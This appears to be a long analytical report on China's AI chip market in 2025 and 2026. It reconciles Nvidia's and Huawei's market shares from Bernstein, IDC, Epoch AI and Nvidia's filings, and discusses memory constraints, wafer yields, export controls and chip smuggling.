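Some of Nvidia's lost sales in 2025 seem to have been the buyers' choice. Nvidia offered a similar card, the RTX 6000D, but Chinese companies showed little interest. Two of Reuters' sources said they were hoping that Washington would allow a more powerful Nvidia chip, so the weak sales are poor evidence that buyers had come to prefer Huawei.

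Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also compete with Huawei in cloud computing and AI models, and Brookings points out that they would rather not depend on a rival for their chips. Switching from Nvidia to Huawei is difficult too. Developers told the Financial Times that CANN, Huawei's software for programming its AI chips, is still well behind Nvidia's CUDA in maturity and ease of use.

Among private buyers, Chinese chips have made the most progress in inference. DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia chips but used Huawei's 950PR to run it, according to Tom's Hardware. ByteDance has reportedly been in talks to buy inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer, and has been evaluating others from Baidu's chip business, Kunlunxin. These decisions show that domestic chips are now good enough for some of the work, though official pressure and the shortage of Nvidia chips may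 also have influenced the buyers.

### The Bloomberg survey

In mid-2026, executives at Chinese companies told Bloomberg they expected to spend 46% of their AI accelerator budgets on domestic products over the next 12 months, up from 30%, according to TrendForce. TrendForce did not report how many executives Bloomberg asked.

Companies may not have planned to spend less on foreign chips, even though an increase of 16 percentage points in a year is large. If the foreign share of a company's budget falls from 70% to 54%, its spending on foreign chips falls by about 23% if the budget stays the same, but doesn't fall if the budget grows by 30%. Growth that large is quite possible, since 80% of the executives said that their infrastructure spending was running over budget, largely because of AI projects.

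The survey answers are also hard to reconcile with Bernstein's forecast. Bernstein expected Nvidia and AMD together to have about 20% of the Chinese market in 2026, but the executives still expected to spend 54% of their accelerator budgets on foreign products. The survey may have under-represented state buyers, or given a small company's answer the same weight as Alibaba's. Some of the executives may also have been budgeting for data centres outside China, which Bernstein's forecast presumably excludes.

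A survey of intentions can show which chips companies expect to buy, but not whether they prefer those chips or feel pressured to choose them. An executive who would gladly buy Nvidia but expects Beijing to refuse permission will budget for domestic chips, and so will one who thinks Huawei offers better value. Plans also change with supply. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, many of these budgets would probably change within weeks.

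### Chips that reached Chinese users another way

Nvidia's official sales in China fell more than Chinese use of its chips did, because some buyers turned to smugglers and others rented them in foreign data centres. Renting them abroad was generally legal until recently. Brookings mentions reports of ByteDance and Alibaba leasing capacity in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, but considers the scale marginal.

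Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) disagree. In *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, they estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that would be roughly 750,000 to one million chips.

Part of their public evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. That gap proves little on its own, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's count of imports from Taiwan.

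The prices are better evidence. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. That range is about right for AI hardware, since an eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $290,000 in China in late 2025, judging by prices reported to Reuters. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at no less than $11 billion in 2026. The total is uncertain because the customs category also includes ordinary servers, but the trade still looks substantial.

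The US government is now trying to close these routes. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop companies based in China and other "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips in other people's data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

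Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?* (2026) reports that smuggling and remote access also came up when Huang, by then back as chief executive, testified to the Senate. Nanos and colleagues cite a Chosun Biz report that Nvidia has asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop deliveries to the Southeast Asian countries on the list. If the new rule works, Nvidia will lose Chinese demand that its China sales never included.

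## How did Huawei make enough chips, and what limits it?

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected Huawei to make 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, up from 507,000 the year before. Epoch AI later estimated the 2025 total at 800,000. Many of these chips contained Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory, which Huawei had mostly acquired before US controls cut off the supply.

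Bernstein's 58% share for Chinese suppliers is based on who sold the chips, not where the parts came from. It would include the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, even though a teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the chip contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

### From wafer to cluster

AI chips are made from silicon wafers, discs about 30 centimetres across. A foundry prints the same circuit dozens of times on each wafer, then cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The 910C has two dies, and the older 910B has one.

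Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo. Huawei needed about 1.8 million dies for its 2025 output, assuming a fifth of the chips failed during assembly. The TSMC dies could therefore have covered the whole year, though Huawei had already used some of them in 2024.

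Huawei's other source of dies was SMIC, which makes them on its 7-nanometre lines. "7-nanometre" is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean more tightly packed circuits. Export controls keep the most advanced printing machines out of China, so SMIC uses older ones and prints the finest layers in several passes. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

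Repeating the TSMC purchase would now be harder. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls under the export controls. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also applies to companies that assemble and test chips.

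Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies. Each 910C needs eight stacks. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign memory, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. The US announced controls on this memory on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month, and Samsung shipped seven million stacks in between.

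Packaging joins the memory to the processor dies. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a slab of silicon, with thousands of fine wires in the slab connecting them. 3DTested says this step takes 30 to 60 days and that it is unclear whether SMIC packages Ascends itself or sends them to a specialist such as JCET.

A packaging failure can ruin good parts. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work, so Huawei would use ten stacks of memory for every finished 910C. Patel and colleagues calculated that 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, but with those losses, the same stacks would be enough for only 1.3 million.

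Finally, Huawei mounts the chips on cards and connects the cards into clusters. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks, and Huawei planned to ship a system of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC was still making the network switches for these clusters, through shell companies. If so, Huawei relied on foreign manufacturing at this stage too, which left SMIC more capacity for Ascends.

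### Was memory already the limit in 2025?

Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could easily have made more than 805,000 Ascends from the available dies but did not have enough memory for them.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that Huawei still had some left. Epoch assumes that Huawei received 80% of the foreign stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. It estimates that in late 2024 and 2025 Huawei used this memory for about 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, which need four stacks each. Allowing for packaging losses, those chips would have used:

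(610,000 × 8 + 300,000 × 4) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

Epoch also estimates that the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs. It thinks memory smuggled in during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for a further 150,000.

If Huawei ended the year with unused memory, either something else limited production or it was saving the memory for 2026. Bernstein's July 2025 list of bottlenecks did not include memory, which fits Epoch's count better. But Epoch calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative", and a modest change in Huawei's share of the stockpile would eliminate the surplus.

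### How many chips does a wafer make?

Yield is the share of the dies on a wafer, or of the finished packages, that work. Defects land more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. A simple model of this is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch AI uses Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip, to illustrate how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of the Kirin dies worked, the defect rate would be about 0.26 per cm², and at that rate only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

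The same defect rate can be applied to Huawei's AI chips. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield. The table uses Epoch's die sizes, Kirin assumption and 80% packaging yield. The other figures are derived, including the number of dies that fit on a round wafer.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
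|---|---|---|
| Dies printed per wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Finished chips per wafer | 5.7 | 20 |
| Finished chips from 20,000 wafers | about 110,000 | about 400,000 |

Smaller dies would give Huawei about three and a half times as many chips from each wafer. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) discusses the same strategy of using advanced packaging to make up for the limits of SMIC's manufacturing.

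By a low estimate, the 20,000 wafers are about one month of SMIC's advanced production. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims for a fivefold increase to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000. Patel and colleagues estimate capacity at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

Tom's Hardware also reports that Huawei aims to make roughly 750,000 units of the 950PR, the first version of the Ascend 950, in 2026. These would take about 37,000 wafers, less than two months of SMIC's capacity even on the low estimate. If only 50% of the Kirin dies worked instead of 70%, Huawei would need about 99,000 wafers, or five months of capacity. That would be a serious constraint, because SMIC also makes phone processors and chips for Huawei's rivals. The calculation also leaves out the 950's smaller input and output dies.

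SMIC's yields are not public, so this example cannot prove that Huawei has enough dies. But it supports Patel and colleagues' view that SMIC could supply far more dies than Huawei had memory for. They estimated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited memory.

New factories will not help much in 2026. The Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* reports that two plants dedicated to Huawei were due to open later in the year. Production takes eight months, so a wafer started after April becomes a finished chip in 2027.

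### The 950PR and $12 billion of orders

The best-known figures for Huawei's AI chip revenue, $7.5 billion in 2025 and about $12 billion expected in 2026, come from the same Financial Times story. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) dates that story to 1 May. The forecast was based on orders Huawei had already received, and people familiar with the matter said it could rise if production grew faster than planned. Huawei did not comment. Tom's Hardware gives the same two figures, so its article is probably not separate evidence for them.

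Most of the orders were for the 950PR, which went into mass production in March. Huawei sells it as an inference chip, and it is best suited to prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt before answering. Prefill needs a lot of calculation but relatively little movement of data to and from memory.

The 950PR gives Huawei a way around the memory shortage. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, the same as the 910C, but that memory moves data half as fast. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR than to HBM. LPDDR is cheaper and slower, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produces it in volume. Epoch bases this partly on a purported photograph of the chip, which shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Tom's Hardware describes the memory as HBM that Huawei designed itself, so Epoch's reading is plausible but unconfirmed.

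Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, the number the Wall Street Journal says Huawei expects to ship. Only about a sixth would use Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Units in 2026 (Epoch AI's median estimates) | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
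| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign memory, Huawei would make fewer than one million Ascend chips in 2026. They expected Chinese HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch's figure of 240,000. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference, but Huawei designed its best-selling chip around such memory.

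The unit estimates and the revenue forecast are hard to reconcile. Dividing $12 billion by 1.5 million chips gives an average price of $8,000, but Epoch assumes the 950DT, the version with faster memory, will cost about $20,000. At that price, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion, more than half the forecast, although the Financial Times says most of the orders were for the 950PR. Huawei planned to launch the 950DT only in the fourth quarter, so much of the revenue from it may fall in 2027. Huawei may also keep some chips for its own cloud business, or Epoch's price may be too high.

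### Are Bernstein's figures independent of Huawei's?

Bernstein's estimate for Huawei matches the reported revenue only for 2026. Diakov's account of Bernstein's model gives roughly $12 billion for that year, about the same as the reported figure. For 2025, gotodistance reports that Chinese suppliers' 58% share was worth $16 billion. If so, Huawei's 40% share would be worth about $11 billion, nearly 50% more than the reported $7.5 billion. The smaller market total of $20.4 billion would give Huawei sales of $8.2 billion, but that total is poorly documented.

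Bernstein did not get its estimates from the Financial Times story, which appeared in May 2026. It had published its market shares by January. The $12 billion figure is harder to date because Diakov's summary is undated. If it comes from the same model as the 50% forecast that became public in December 2025, it predates the story by about five months.

The two figures could still share a source. Bernstein talks to Huawei's customers and suppliers, and the Financial Times spoke to people who knew about Huawei's orders. When buyers want more chips than Huawei can make, its orders will tend to match its production plan, which those customers and suppliers may know. So the agreement on $12 billion is good evidence of what Huawei planned to sell, but weaker evidence of what it would deliver.

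It also doesn't show Huawei's market share, which depends on other companies' sales too. As a partial check, Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to the Financial Times, close to the $19 billion in Bernstein's model. Those totals would give Huawei between 57% and 63% of Chinese suppliers' sales. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* also forecasts that Huawei will have more than half in 2026, but measured by number of chips, out of 2.123 million high-end accelerators from all Chinese vendors.

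Huawei's AI chip revenue figures may include sales outside China, but that earlier doubt now looks less important. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put its overseas launch on hold, so nearly all of its 2026 AI chip revenue should come from China.

### Bernstein's forecast to 2028

Bernstein expects Chinese companies to be able to meet all of China's demand for AI chips within two years. The output and demand figures in the table below are in billions of dollars and come from gotodistance and Diakov, neither of whom gives demand for 2026. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

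| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' output | 16 | 19 | 39 | 91 |
| Growth on the previous year | | 19% | 105% | 133% |
| Demand in China | 37 | | 69 | 88 |
| Output as a share of demand | 43% | | 57% | 103% |

The Bernstein report behind these numbers is not public. Zuhair credits a chart posted by Jukan, an online commentator on the chip industry. The other accounts may come from the same chart, so their agreement mostly shows that people copied the numbers correctly.

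The 2027 figures roughly match a July 2025 Bernstein projection, which had Chinese vendors supplying about 55% of the market by 2027. The later series implies 57%. In July, Bernstein also thought supply might catch up with demand by 2027 and push prices down. Its later forecast has the shortage lasting through 2027, so it appears to have moved the catch-up date back by about a year.

Almost all the optimism in Bernstein's forecast comes from its 2028 figure, which adds $52 billion of output in a single year. That figure is an outlier even among investment banks. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese suppliers providing 86% of it, or about $58 billion. That is well below what Bernstein expects them to produce in 2028.

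Goldman Sachs is also more cautious about wafers. It expects China's supply of wafers at 7 nanometres and below to grow by 46% a year through 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). That would roughly double supply between 2026 and 2028, while Bernstein expects the value of Chinese AI chips to rise almost fivefold. Better yields, higher prices or a larger share of wafers for AI chips would have to make up the difference. This is possible, since moving from the 910C to the 950 could more than triple the number of chips per wafer, but memory for those chips is harder to obtain.

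### Epoch AI's case that memory will hold Huawei back

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's much less optimistic forecast. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei's output depends on what CXMT can make and what smugglers can bring in.

Epoch's model starts with the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month. Based on SemiAnalysis estimates, the model assumes this number rises from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later, then to 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in the model in 2026, but only 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. A smaller company, XMC, adds a tenth as much memory as CXMT, all of it for Huawei. The model also assumes that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend.

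The result for 2028 is about one million "H100-equivalents", a measure of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is 880,000. Huawei would therefore make only slightly more computing power in 2028 than in 2026, while Bernstein expects Chinese output to grow almost fivefold over the same two years.

The comparison is a little unfair to Huawei because Epoch's 2026 figure includes chips with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory, while its 2028 figure counts only chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei's 2028 output would be higher if it kept making chips with slower memory, like the 950PR. Epoch leaves these out of its baseline because Huawei's published plans to 2029 show no sign of more of them, though it accepts that a severe shortage could change those plans.

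CXMT's yields are another large uncertainty. According to a Reuters report summarised in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, a more advanced type of HBM, by the end of 2026, but only 20% to 30% of its chips worked. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%. At a yield of 25%, CXMT would need nearly three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of working memory.

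Stacking lowers yields because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers had a 15% chance of failing, only 27% of the stacks would work. Cutting that chance to 5% would raise the yield to 66%, so moderate improvements at each step could greatly increase CXMT's output.

CXMT's decision to start production at such a low yield could reflect confidence or desperation. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the decision to China's memory shortage and restrictions on importing critical equipment. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* is more positive, saying CXMT's first small batches could ease a key constraint on Chinese AI chips.

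### Which assumptions divide the two forecasts?

Memory is the main limit. Bernstein expects Huawei's shortage to ease, but none of the public accounts explains where the memory would come from or gives a yield for CXMT. Epoch states its assumptions about wafers, yields and Huawei's share, so readers can check them.

The forecasts also measure different things. Bernstein compares Chinese output with Chinese demand in dollars, while Epoch compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output in computing power. Chinese companies could meet demand at home and still produce far less computing power than Nvidia.

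But the different units do not explain the whole gap. If Huawei still has half of Chinese sales in 2028, it would sell about $45 billion of Bernstein's $91 billion. The Ascend 960, which Epoch expects Huawei to be making that year, should be roughly equal to one H100, so Epoch's forecast amounts to about one million chips. Huawei would have to charge about $45,000 each, more than the roughly $40,000 Epoch gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. To reach $45 billion at a lower price, Huawei would need much more memory than Epoch expects, or a large business in chips that do not use HBM.

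Some of the disagreement is about timing. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China's memory makers devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, which would let Huawei produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That jump is as dramatic as Bernstein's but comes two years later. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is closer to Bernstein on timing. It also says that memory determines how fast production can grow, but it puts China one product cycle behind and describes 2028 as a natural opportunity to catch up.

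Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processor dies vertically. In May 2026 Bernstein wrote that combining dies could eventually let SMIC match the density of a much more advanced TSMC process, but Epoch does not expect an Ascend chip to use Huawei's version of this technique until 2030.

Supply is clearly tight in 2026. Bernstein's figures show Chinese output growing by only 19% that year, and TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes advanced processors, HBM and CoWoS packaging as all severely constrained. Tom's Hardware reports that the 950PR's price rose by about 20% on strong demand.

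Bernstein's 2028 figure deserves much less confidence, because it depends on memory that China's manufacturers have not yet shown they can produce. The best early indicator is CXMT's yield. If it rises towards SK Hynix's 70% during 2027, Epoch's baseline will probably look too low. If it stays near 25%, Huawei could have plenty of processor dies but too little memory to turn them into chips.

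## Why did another count put Nvidia far ahead in 2025?

IDC found that Nvidia shipped 2.7 times as many AI cards in China as Huawei in 2025, while Bernstein estimated that the two companies had equal shares. IDC counted cards and Bernstein probably measured sales by value, which explains some of the difference. But IDC's figure for Nvidia is far too high to consist mostly of H20s. It probably includes more than a million cheaper cards, and perhaps some chips that reached China through other countries.

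### IDC's figures

*Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 2026) takes its figures from an IDC report that Reuters reviewed. Of about 4 million cards shipped in China in 2025, Nvidia supplied around 2.2 million (55%), AMD about 160,000 (4%) and Chinese companies 1.65 million (41%). Huawei shipped about 812,000, or 20% of the total. Alibaba's chip design unit, T-Head, came second among the Chinese suppliers with about 265,000. Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped around 116,000 each.

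Reuters later corrected its story "to clarify attribution" but did not change the numbers. Khaleej Times's copy still has "IDC says" in its headline, while the corrected headline does not. Both versions attribute the figures to a report Reuters had reviewed, so the correction seems to be about whether IDC had made the claim publicly, and it gives no reason to doubt the count.

IDC's figure for Huawei's 2025 shipments is close to Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's figures for Huawei's production that year. Production differs from shipments, and the three firms may have used some of the same sources, but nothing suggests that IDC badly miscounted Huawei's chips. IDC and Bernstein disagree mostly about Nvidia.

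### What the two counts imply about prices

Dividing Bernstein's revenue estimate for each supplier by IDC's unit count gives an average price per card. Neither firm published these prices, and they are realistic only if both firms counted the same products. The table applies Bernstein's market shares to its reported market total of $20.4 billion.

| Supplier | Units (IDC) | Unit share | Revenue share (Bernstein) | Implied price per card |
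|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 40% | $3,700 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 40% | $10,000 |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | 2% | $2,600 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 4% | $7,000 |
| Other Chinese suppliers | 722,000 | 18% | 14% | $4,000 |

Huawei's implied price is believable. It would fall only slightly, to about $9,200, using the $7.5 billion of revenue reported by the Financial Times instead of Bernstein's $8.2 billion.

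Nvidia's implied price is much too low for the H20. When Nvidia began taking orders for the chip in early 2024, Reuters reported prices of $12,000 to $15,000 a card, three to four times the implied average. At $12,000 each, 2.2 million H20s would have cost more than $26 billion, well over Bernstein's figure for the whole market.

Accounts of Bernstein's work also imply a larger market total of $27.6 billion, but Nvidia's average price would still be only about $5,000 in a market that size. For 2.2 million Nvidia cards to average $12,000 each and make up 40% of the market, Chinese buyers would have had to spend $66 billion on AI chips that year.

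Given IDC's unit counts, Huawei and Nvidia could have had equal revenue only if the average Huawei card cost 2.7 times as much as the average Nvidia card. That is possible if most of the Nvidia cards were much cheaper than the H20.

AMD's implied price is even lower than Nvidia's. Bernstein's 2% figure for AMD is rounded, so the price could be a quarter higher or lower. Still, both companies' implied prices would be low if IDC had counted inexpensive cards that Bernstein left out.

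### Nvidia's own accounts

The sales figures Nvidia must report to US regulators every quarter provide a third check. Its financial year ends on the last Sunday in January, so "fiscal 2026" ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026. That period leaves out most of January 2025, when Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely in China, and includes most of January 2026, when it sold almost none there.

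| Period | Revenue from customers based in China, all products | H20 sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 27 July 2025 | $13.6 billion (derived) | $4.6 billion, all before 9 April |
| 28 July to 26 October 2025 | $3.0 billion | about $50 million |
| 27 October 2025 to 25 January 2026 | $3.1 billion (derived) | about $10 million (derived) |
| Fiscal 2026 | $19.7 billion | about $4.7 billion (derived) |

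The revenue figures, which include Hong Kong, come from Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report, and *Segment Information*, a note in its annual accounts. Nvidia (2025) reported the $4.6 billion of H20 sales in its results for the quarter to 27 April and said the new licence requirement had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. It said on its earnings call that the H20 had no market outside China, so all $4.6 billion can count as Chinese sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the following quarter but sold some of its H20 inventory elsewhere.

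Nvidia's H20 revenue under Washington's licences totalled only about $60 million, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, published in February 2026. In July 2025, Bernstein had expected $10.5 billion. At $12,000 a card, $60 million would buy 5,000 H20s.

Comparing these figures with Bernstein's requires adding H20 sales from the first 26 days of 2025. Those sales were worth about $1.7 billion if Nvidia sold H20s at the same rate as between 27 January and 8 April, or about $0.9 billion if it sold them at the slower pace of 2024. Nvidia's H20 sales in China for calendar 2025 were therefore probably between $5.5 billion and $6.3 billion, or 67% to 77% of the $8.2 billion that Bernstein's estimate implies for all Nvidia AI chips. Bernstein's figure presumably includes some other Nvidia products, but it is reasonable for a count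 of official AI chip sales.

At first sight, Nvidia's total China revenue is much harder to reconcile with Bernstein's estimate. It was $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026, more than twice Bernstein's figure for Nvidia and almost as large as the one for the entire market. If sales were even within each quarter, converting to calendar 2025 would raise the total slightly, to about $21 billion.

However, this revenue includes gaming cards, networking equipment and car chips as well as AI chips. Nvidia also classifies it by where the customer has its headquarters, not where the products go. If ByteDance buys chips directly from Nvidia for a data centre in Malaysia, the sale counts as Chinese revenue. So does a sale to a Chinese server maker that then sells the chips in Europe. But a sale to a Taiwanese company that builds servers for Alibaba counts as Taiwanese revenue.

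These rules have a large effect. Nvidia used to classify revenue by the customer's billing address, but switched to the location of the customer's headquarters in the quarter to October 2025. For fiscal 2025, the old method gave China revenue of $17.1 billion, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. The new method gives $25.0 billion for the same sales, 46% more.

Nvidia's accounts also suggest that Chinese companies bought a lot of data-centre equipment other than H20s. In the six months to 27 July 2025, customers based in China spent at least $9.0 billion on Nvidia products other than H20s. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from everything except data centres was only $10.6 billion in that period. Chinese customers cannot plausibly have bought 85% of all the gaming cards, workstation cards and car chips Nvidia sold, so much of the $9.0 billion was probably for data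 centres.

Some of that equipment may have been networking hardware, and Chinese companies could legally install more powerful Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Bernstein would have had good reason to leave both out of an estimate of AI chip sales in China. Its estimate could therefore still be right, but the $19.7 billion shows that Chinese companies remained much bigger customers of Nvidia than Nvidia's 40% share suggests.

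### Which Nvidia cards did IDC count?

Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025 came to between 370,000 and 525,000 cards, at $12,000 to $15,000 each. IDC's count of 2.2 million must therefore include about 1.7 to 1.8 million other cards, or H20s that Nvidia had sold earlier.

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC figures in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Reuters report. That implies Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025 and, if IDC counted both years the same way, about 1.0 million in the second half.

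Nvidia sold almost no H20s to China in the second half of 2025, but by IDC's count it shipped about twice as many cards as Huawei. Huawei's shipments work out to roughly 500,000 for those six months. Most of the Nvidia cards must have been models other than the H20.

The most likely explanation is that IDC's count included many of Nvidia's cheaper cards. Companies can put Nvidia's workstation and gaming cards in servers and run AI models on them. Nvidia's total revenue from customers based in China was $6.0 billion between late July 2025 and late January 2026. If those customers had bought all one million cards that IDC counted and nothing else from Nvidia, the average price would have been $6,000. They also bought other products, so the real average was lower, unless many of the cards came through foreign companies.

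If Bernstein and IDC counted the same products, the Nvidia cards other than the H20 would have cost only about $1,100 to $1,500 each, which fits gaming cards better than workstation cards. At those prices, 1.7 to 1.8 million cards would have brought in $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, or 12% to 17% of Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue in fiscal 2026. Buyers in China could easily have bought that many gaming cards, though most presumably wanted them for games.

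There is less evidence that workstation cards sold in large numbers. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news, reported that Nvidia's workstation-class RTX 6000D sold poorly in China and that the country's internet regulator banned technology companies from buying it. Sales of the RTX 6000D could hardly account for a million cards in six months.

According to Reuters, IDC's 2025 figures cover the market for "AI accelerator" servers. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) describes the later count as covering data-centre accelerators. Neither description seems to include cards sold for gaming, but a gaming card in a server might qualify. IDC did not say which products its 2026 Nvidia figure included.

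**Chips bought through other countries** could also explain some of the difference. IDC did not say whether its 2026 figure included the B200 and B300, advanced Nvidia chips that US rules bar from China. If IDC counted hardware arriving in China, its figures might include smuggled chips.

But smuggling was probably too small to explain the whole gap. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies at most about one million restricted Nvidia chips in China, and these arrived over several years. Even if all of them had arrived in 2025 and IDC had counted every one, about 700,000 cards would remain unexplained.

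Nvidia's accounts are consistent with some indirect sales to China. Companies headquartered in Taiwan, which build many of the world's AI servers, bought $42.3 billion of Nvidia products in fiscal 2026. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from these companies came from end customers in the United States and Europe. Up to $10.2 billion therefore came from end customers elsewhere, and the accounts do not show how much of that came from China. Some of it may have been for H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell there until April 2025.

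Smuggled chips would affect the comparison much more in dollars than in units because they are expensive. At $30,000 each, 200,000 of them would add $6 billion to Nvidia's $8.2 billion and put Nvidia far ahead of Huawei. Bernstein's estimate of parity is therefore best read as covering official sales, and a count of all the chips that reached Chinese data centres might produce a different result.

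**Shipment timing** cannot explain much of the gap. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to a customer such as a server maker, but the finished server may not reach its buyer for months, so some H20s sold in late 2024 could appear in IDC's 2025 count. Nvidia's China revenue for the quarter to 26 January 2025, derived from its annual accounts, was $7.8 billion. Even if all of that came from H20s at $12,000 each, and IDC counted every one in 2025, that would account for about 650,000 cards and leave more than a million unexplained. Buyers short of chips would also have had little reason to leave a million H20s waiting until the second half of the year.

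The two counts probably differ mainly because they define an AI chip differently, which determines whether Nvidia's cheaper cards are included. Bernstein's July 2025 model included only the H20 and the planned B30 for Nvidia. Its later estimate leaves $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion for Nvidia chips other than the H20. That is enough for some additional products, but not for more than a million expensive cards.

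IDC and Bernstein may also treat Chinese companies' in-house chips differently. Alibaba owns T-Head and can use its chips without selling them. IDC can count these chips when they ship, but an analyst measuring revenue has to leave them out or assign them a price. This might explain why T-Head is Huawei's closest Chinese rival in IDC's figures but is not listed separately in public accounts of Bernstein's 2025 estimate.

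A revenue estimate that included every card IDC counted would probably have put Nvidia ahead. If the 1.7 to 1.8 million other Nvidia cards had sold for an average of $3,000, Nvidia's sales would have been about $11 billion. With the rest of Bernstein's estimate unchanged, Nvidia would have had about 48% of the market and Huawei about 35%. The two companies come out level only if many of these cards are left out or were very cheap.

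Leaving them out is reasonable for an investor who wants to know how Huawei's Ascend is doing against the chips it was designed to replace. Someone counting the processors Chinese companies have for running AI models would have more reason to include them. IDC's 55% is a poor guide to Nvidia's revenue from data-centre AI chips in China, as is Bernstein's 40% to the number of Nvidia cards Chinese companies were using.

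### Huang's "95% to zero"

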